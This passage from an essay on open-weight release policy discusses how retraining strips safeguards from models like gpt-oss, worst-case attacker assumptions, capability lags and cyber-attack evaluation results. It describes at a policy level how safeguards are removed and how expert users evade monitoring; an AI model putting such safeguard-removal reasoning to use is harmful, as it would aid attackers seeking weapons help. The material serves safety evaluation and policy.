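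The assumed attacker is also more skilled than the novices whom the High threshold for biology concerns, who couldn't have done the retraining. Wallace and colleagues note that assembling some of the data took more expertise than a novice would have, and think this helps them estimate an upper limit on the help a novice could get. The estimate is pessimistic for a novice working alone. But a skilled group could retrain the model and publish the result, so testing the best version anyone could make is the right approach for novices too.

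### Open-weight models since gpt-oss

The results for gpt-oss are a poor guide to the open-weight models of late 2026. Kimi K3 completed the AI Security Institute's 32-step network attack once in ten attempts, whereas the retrained gpt-oss failed on every simulated network when it had no hints. The networks differ, so the results aren't directly comparable, but the improvement is probably real. Zhang also reports that Kimi K2.5 led all models at searching and browsing the web when it came out in January 2026. Web browsing had been one of the main sources of improvement in OpenAI's biology version of gpt-oss.

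If Epoch AI's estimated lag of six months to a year for open-weight models also holds in biology, open-weight models similar to Claude Opus 4, the first model under ASL-3, appeared roughly between November 2025 and May 2026. Equivalents of Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, would appear between December 2026 and June 2027. The lag in biology may differ from the general one, and some developers might withhold a model that proved dangerous in tests. But even if a company spends $100 million a year protecting its weights, attackers may be able to get the same abilities elsewhere within several months.

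Those months are still useful if governments and companies use them to patch software, prepare vaccines or tighten checks on orders for genetic material.

### Which attacker should a developer assume when release can't be undone?

The developer of a hosted model can assume a modest attacker at first and strengthen its safeguards if that assumption turns out to be wrong. The developer of an open-weight model has to consider everyone who might use the model for as long as it remains useful, including people who can't yet afford to retrain it. Suppose, for illustration, that retraining costs $2 million today and the cost halves every year. After three years it would be $250,000, well within the budget of an OC3 operation. A developer that tests only against today's typical criminal could underestimate the attackers of a few years later.

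OpenAI's assumption of a seven-figure budget is a reasonable minimum for the person who alters the model. The developer should make separate assumptions about who will use the altered model, and test how much it helps both novices and expert teams. Expert teams matter even if the model barely helps novices, because nobody can later close their accounts or check their conversations for signs of a weapons project.

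Anthropic's 2025 policy required tests showing that realistic attackers were highly unlikely to get consistent, dangerous help from a model. In a footnote, Anthropic admitted that such tests might be impossible to pass once the weights were released, because retraining removes safeguards so easily. Under that standard, a developer could probably publish the weights only of models too weak to need the safeguards.

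Many developers of open-weight models would object that this is too strict. Open release lets researchers study models and keeps a few companies from controlling the technology, as Zhang acknowledges. If an equally capable model is already available, withholding another one achieves little, which was part of OpenAI's case for releasing gpt-oss. But that argument doesn't apply to the first release at a new level of ability. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases, each slightly better than the last, could gradually bring open-weight models to High or Critical capability. A developer can avoid this by setting an absolute limit as well as comparing its model with others.

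A developer could also host a model for six months, watch how people try to misuse it, and then decide whether to publish the weights. It would learn more about careless attackers than about skilled teams that avoid monitoring, so it would still need to test the model against a well-funded attacker before releasing the weights.
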